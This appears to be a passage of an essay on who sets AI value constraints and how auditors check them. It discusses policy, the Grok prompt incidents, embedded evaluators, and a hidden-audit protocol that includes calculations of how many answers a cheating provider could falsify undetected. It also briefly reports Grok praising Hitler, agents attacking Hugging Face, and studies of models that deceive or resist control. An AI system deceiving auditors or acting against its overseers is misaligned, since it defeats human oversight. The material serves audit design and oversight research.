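| Concept bottleneck | Decisions based on factors that nobody approved | The design of the network and labels for each concept | Try to predict an excluded factor from the concept scores, beyond what their true values reveal |
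| Projection or LEACE | A known concept that the model should not use at a given layer | The activations of the running model | Train new linear and non-linear probes on later layers, and measure the sensitivity score of the final decisions |
| Checked world model | Harmful actions that people can define precisely, whatever their cause inside the network | Control over the system's actions, but not necessarily its weights | Compare the world model's predictions with new records from the real setting, for each group affected |

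## Deciding who sets the constraints and who checks them

The same tool can remove a slant from a model or add one. A developer who subtracts a party direction from a model's activations can add it instead by changing a minus sign to a plus. A developer can also train a model on documents about loyalty to a firm in the same way as on documents about fair dealing. Constraints therefore serve whoever sets them, as do the pointers to concepts discussed earlier.

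A slant that an operator installs can look like a correction. In the earlier two-party example, the halfway point between the parties' average scores was 1.9. Suppose the operator declares 2.2 neutral and adjusts every answer to match. An answer that started at 1.9 moves 0.3 towards the first party, and the operator can describe this as removing a lean towards the second.

### Governments and owners that have set a model's values

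In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not what companies offer the public. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December by White House budget director Russell Vought, tells agencies how to apply the order. Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

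The government's stated aim is reliable answers without ideological bias. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has called DEI the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Naming only one side's dogma is an odd way to define neutrality. Vought's guidance leaves out the example, and Axios compares it to how a government would treat any high-risk contract.

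Supporters of the order can cite a report from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The institute found that models across the industry lean centre-left, according to Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*. It wants companies to disclose the values they prioritise and how they test for bias, which is a milder remedy than the order.

The guidance also relies heavily on disclosure. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of tests that compare the model's answers across matched political prompts, or any changes the vendor made to comply with another country's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal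 site Lawfare, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get weak scrutiny.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own contracting guidance that May. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

China's rules reach further, because they apply to services for the general public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The same article requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics when choosing data and designing models. The government's stated reasons are national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical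 thresholds for some of these requirements. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A developer could use the same methods to meet the demands for both fairness and political loyalty.

Changing Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, required neither a law nor retraining. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July the published prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI removed the line, apologised, and blamed an update that contained outdated code. Throughout, xAI's declared goal was a truth-seeking chatbot, and truth-seeking is also the first of Vought's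 two principles.

An auditor who examined Grok's weights in April 2025 could not have found the instruction that caused trouble in May, because it was in the prompt. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see such instructions, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Who could choose the constraints

A developer that sets the constraints alone can act quickly, and it knows its model best. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution this way. Publishing the constraints lets outsiders object, but the developer can ignore them. It also has a conflict of interest when a bias in the model favours its own products.

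In 2023 Anthropic also asked the public how an AI should behave, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI that it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults voted on statements and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements that had support across different groups of voters into a constitution. They then trained one small model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's.

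The two constitutions shared about half of their content. The models scored about the same on language and maths tests and had similar political leanings, but the public's model showed less social bias on BBQ, the benchmark used in the cue experiments described earlier. This shows that public input is practical and need not make a model less capable. But a search for broad agreement leaves out the most divisive statements, which are often where a slant would matter most. Anthropic also chose whom to ask and helped decide which statements to keep. It held the weights afterwards, and nothing in the experiment would have stopped it from retraining the model.

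Law can constrain an unwilling developer, but it also shifts power from the company to the government, as the Chinese rules show. A rule about outputs also doesn't require the company to change the model's weights. If the law requires balanced answers on matched prompts, a company can comply and still keep a party direction in the model that it could use later.

Users could set the constraints themselves. Vought's guidance leaves room for this, since it permits partisan answers when a user asks for them. In a chatbot, that seems a reasonable way to handle political disagreement. It works less well when the system makes decisions about someone else. The user of a lending model is the bank, and the applicant can't change the settings. Users also choose from options the developer wrote, and those choices are applied on top of whatever the weights already contain.

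Openly released weights give users much more power to set a model's values. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. DeepSeek couldn't prevent that, and it couldn't have prevented someone from retraining R1 to favour a different government either, so open release spreads that power without ensuring that anyone uses it well.

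### How much an auditor needs to see

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions is hard to find by trial and error, and a bad answer doesn't reveal its cause. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internals to search for harmful inputs, study its representations, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Anthropic's contest to find an aim planted in a model supports this, since the only team that failed was the one without the training data.

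Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, just before release. By then a faulty model may already have caused harm inside the company or tried to corrupt its successor. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because its business is evaluating AI systems, but the argument also applies to slants. An auditor who gets only the finished model can't compare several stages of training, as the developer can, to see when a preference for the developer's own products first appeared.

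Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Leaks are a serious concern because a copied model is worth a lot of money and a thief could remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues think companies can manage the risk with secure premises, legal agreements and software that lets auditors run white-box tests without downloading the weights.

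The same secrecy affects what the public learns. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a plausible reason to redact a study of development speed. It would be a much weaker reason to redact a report that a model favours certain firms, because an auditor can publish the size of a bias without explaining how to build the model.

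### When the auditor sees a different model

Even generous access doesn't guarantee the auditor is examining the system that customers use. A company could send the auditor's account to a fairer model, switch off a steering vector during the audit, or alter individual answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real case. A 2025 Reuters investigation reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

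Godinot and colleagues study systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving or refusing a loan. The auditor measures d, the gap in approval rates between two groups, and the system passes if d is no more than a limit, ε. If the smaller group in the audit has n members, changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n. A cheating provider therefore has to change at least (d − ε) × n answers to pass. With 200 men and 200 women and a gap one percentage point over the limit, that is only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

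Their protocol hides the auditor's choice of cases:

1. The provider and auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider records the model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which lets the auditor detect any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor picks cases at random and looks up their answers using private information retrieval, a form of encryption that keeps the provider from learning which entries the auditor read.
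4. The auditor calculates the gap, and compares a few answers with ones obtained separately, for example by using the service as an ordinary customer.

A provider that wants to cheat now has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set, and each falsified answer might be one the auditor can check. The table shows the result for COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, with race as the protected characteristic. The model's gap was 0.164 and the limit was half that. The auditor had 50 answers to compare, and the calculation assumes the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one.

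| | Answers in the set | Answers falsified | Share falsified | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit | 1,389 | 39 | 2.8% | 68% |
| Hidden audit | 2,778 | 156 | 5.6% | 90% |

Godinot and colleagues conclude that the protocol forces a dishonest provider to falsify far more answers. Their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. The 156 changes in the table remove the gap entirely, but the provider only needs to bring it below the limit.

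A rough calculation with the normal curve suggests that about 94 changes would give the provider the 80% chance of passing that the experiment was meant to represent. The auditor would then detect the cheating about 75% of the time. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of passing could change 78 answers, or 2.8% of the set, and face the same 68% risk of detection as in the ordinary audit. Hiding the cases still prevents the easiest form of cheating, but it improves detection less than the table implies.

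The protocol also works poorly when one group is small. On a dataset of hateful posts where the smallest language group made up about 8% of cases, the chance of detection was below 3% even with 50 answers to compare. The protocol assumes that a regulator can make the provider take part, that the candidate cases resemble real ones, and that the provider rarely recognises the answers the auditor can check. Godinot and colleagues call it a proof of concept and suggest choosing cases so that each group is well represented.

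This method tests only outputs, but its last step would also help a white-box auditor. After studying a copy of the model, the auditor could buy access to the commercial product through an ordinary account and send both the same prompts many times. If the two sets of answers differ by more than random variation, the product includes something the auditor didn't receive, such as another system prompt or a steering vector. The comparison would miss a change that takes effect only after a rare trigger.

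### What the present rules and promises open to auditors

Of the arrangements compared here, the EU's AI Act provides the strongest legal basis for inspecting a model's internals. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which is broad enough to cover activations. But the Commission can carry out these evaluations only when a company's documents are insufficient to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. A chatbot's mild preference for one supplier might meet neither condition.

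American companies have instead made promises. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes.

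Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators start with less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

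In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI named four research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with the public rules.

| Arrangement | What the checker gets | Representations or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing guidance | Vendors' documents and, on request, their bias tests and system prompts | Behaviour. Agencies should avoid demanding weights where practicable |
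| EU AI Act | Documents, then technical access to the model if needed | Either |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material | Behaviour, and perhaps some representations |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints and data for four months | Mainly behaviour, and whether the reasoning behind it is detectable |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints and monitoring records for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Behaviour |
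| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests for six weeks | Behaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Representations |

The ban on disclosing architecture could matter a good deal for work on representations, because an auditor who wants to train probes has to know at least which layers exist and what their activations look like. Anthropic could supply that through a tool that returns activations from numbered layers and keeps the rest of the design secret.

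Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four outside assessors whose stated job is to study the model's internal representations, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

The assignments concern models that deceive people, resist control or exploit their training rewards. None specifically includes looking for bias towards a party, a social group or OpenAI itself. METR could look for such bias, because it can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo's search for models that covertly work against their developers might reveal some planted aims, but it would be less likely to reveal an aim that the developer wanted.

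Critics also think the access falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

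The terms for publication are better than those complaints suggest. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it dislikes it. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't confirm it independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it, but it can report that OpenAI refused to give one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. The explanation is especially useful when an assessor reports no slant, because it shows readers whether the assessor was able to look for it.

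An evaluator's financial ties to a developer can also compromise its checks. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. An independent fund or a regulator could choose and pay evaluators instead, so that developers couldn't reward lenient ones.

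A company can also withdraw access that it gives voluntarily. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with the UK's AI Security Institute before, but declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz) describes a second essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include. A law could give auditors a right to inspect that the company couldn't withdraw. To help them detect value skews, it would also have to let them read activations and compare the model they inspect with the one customers use.
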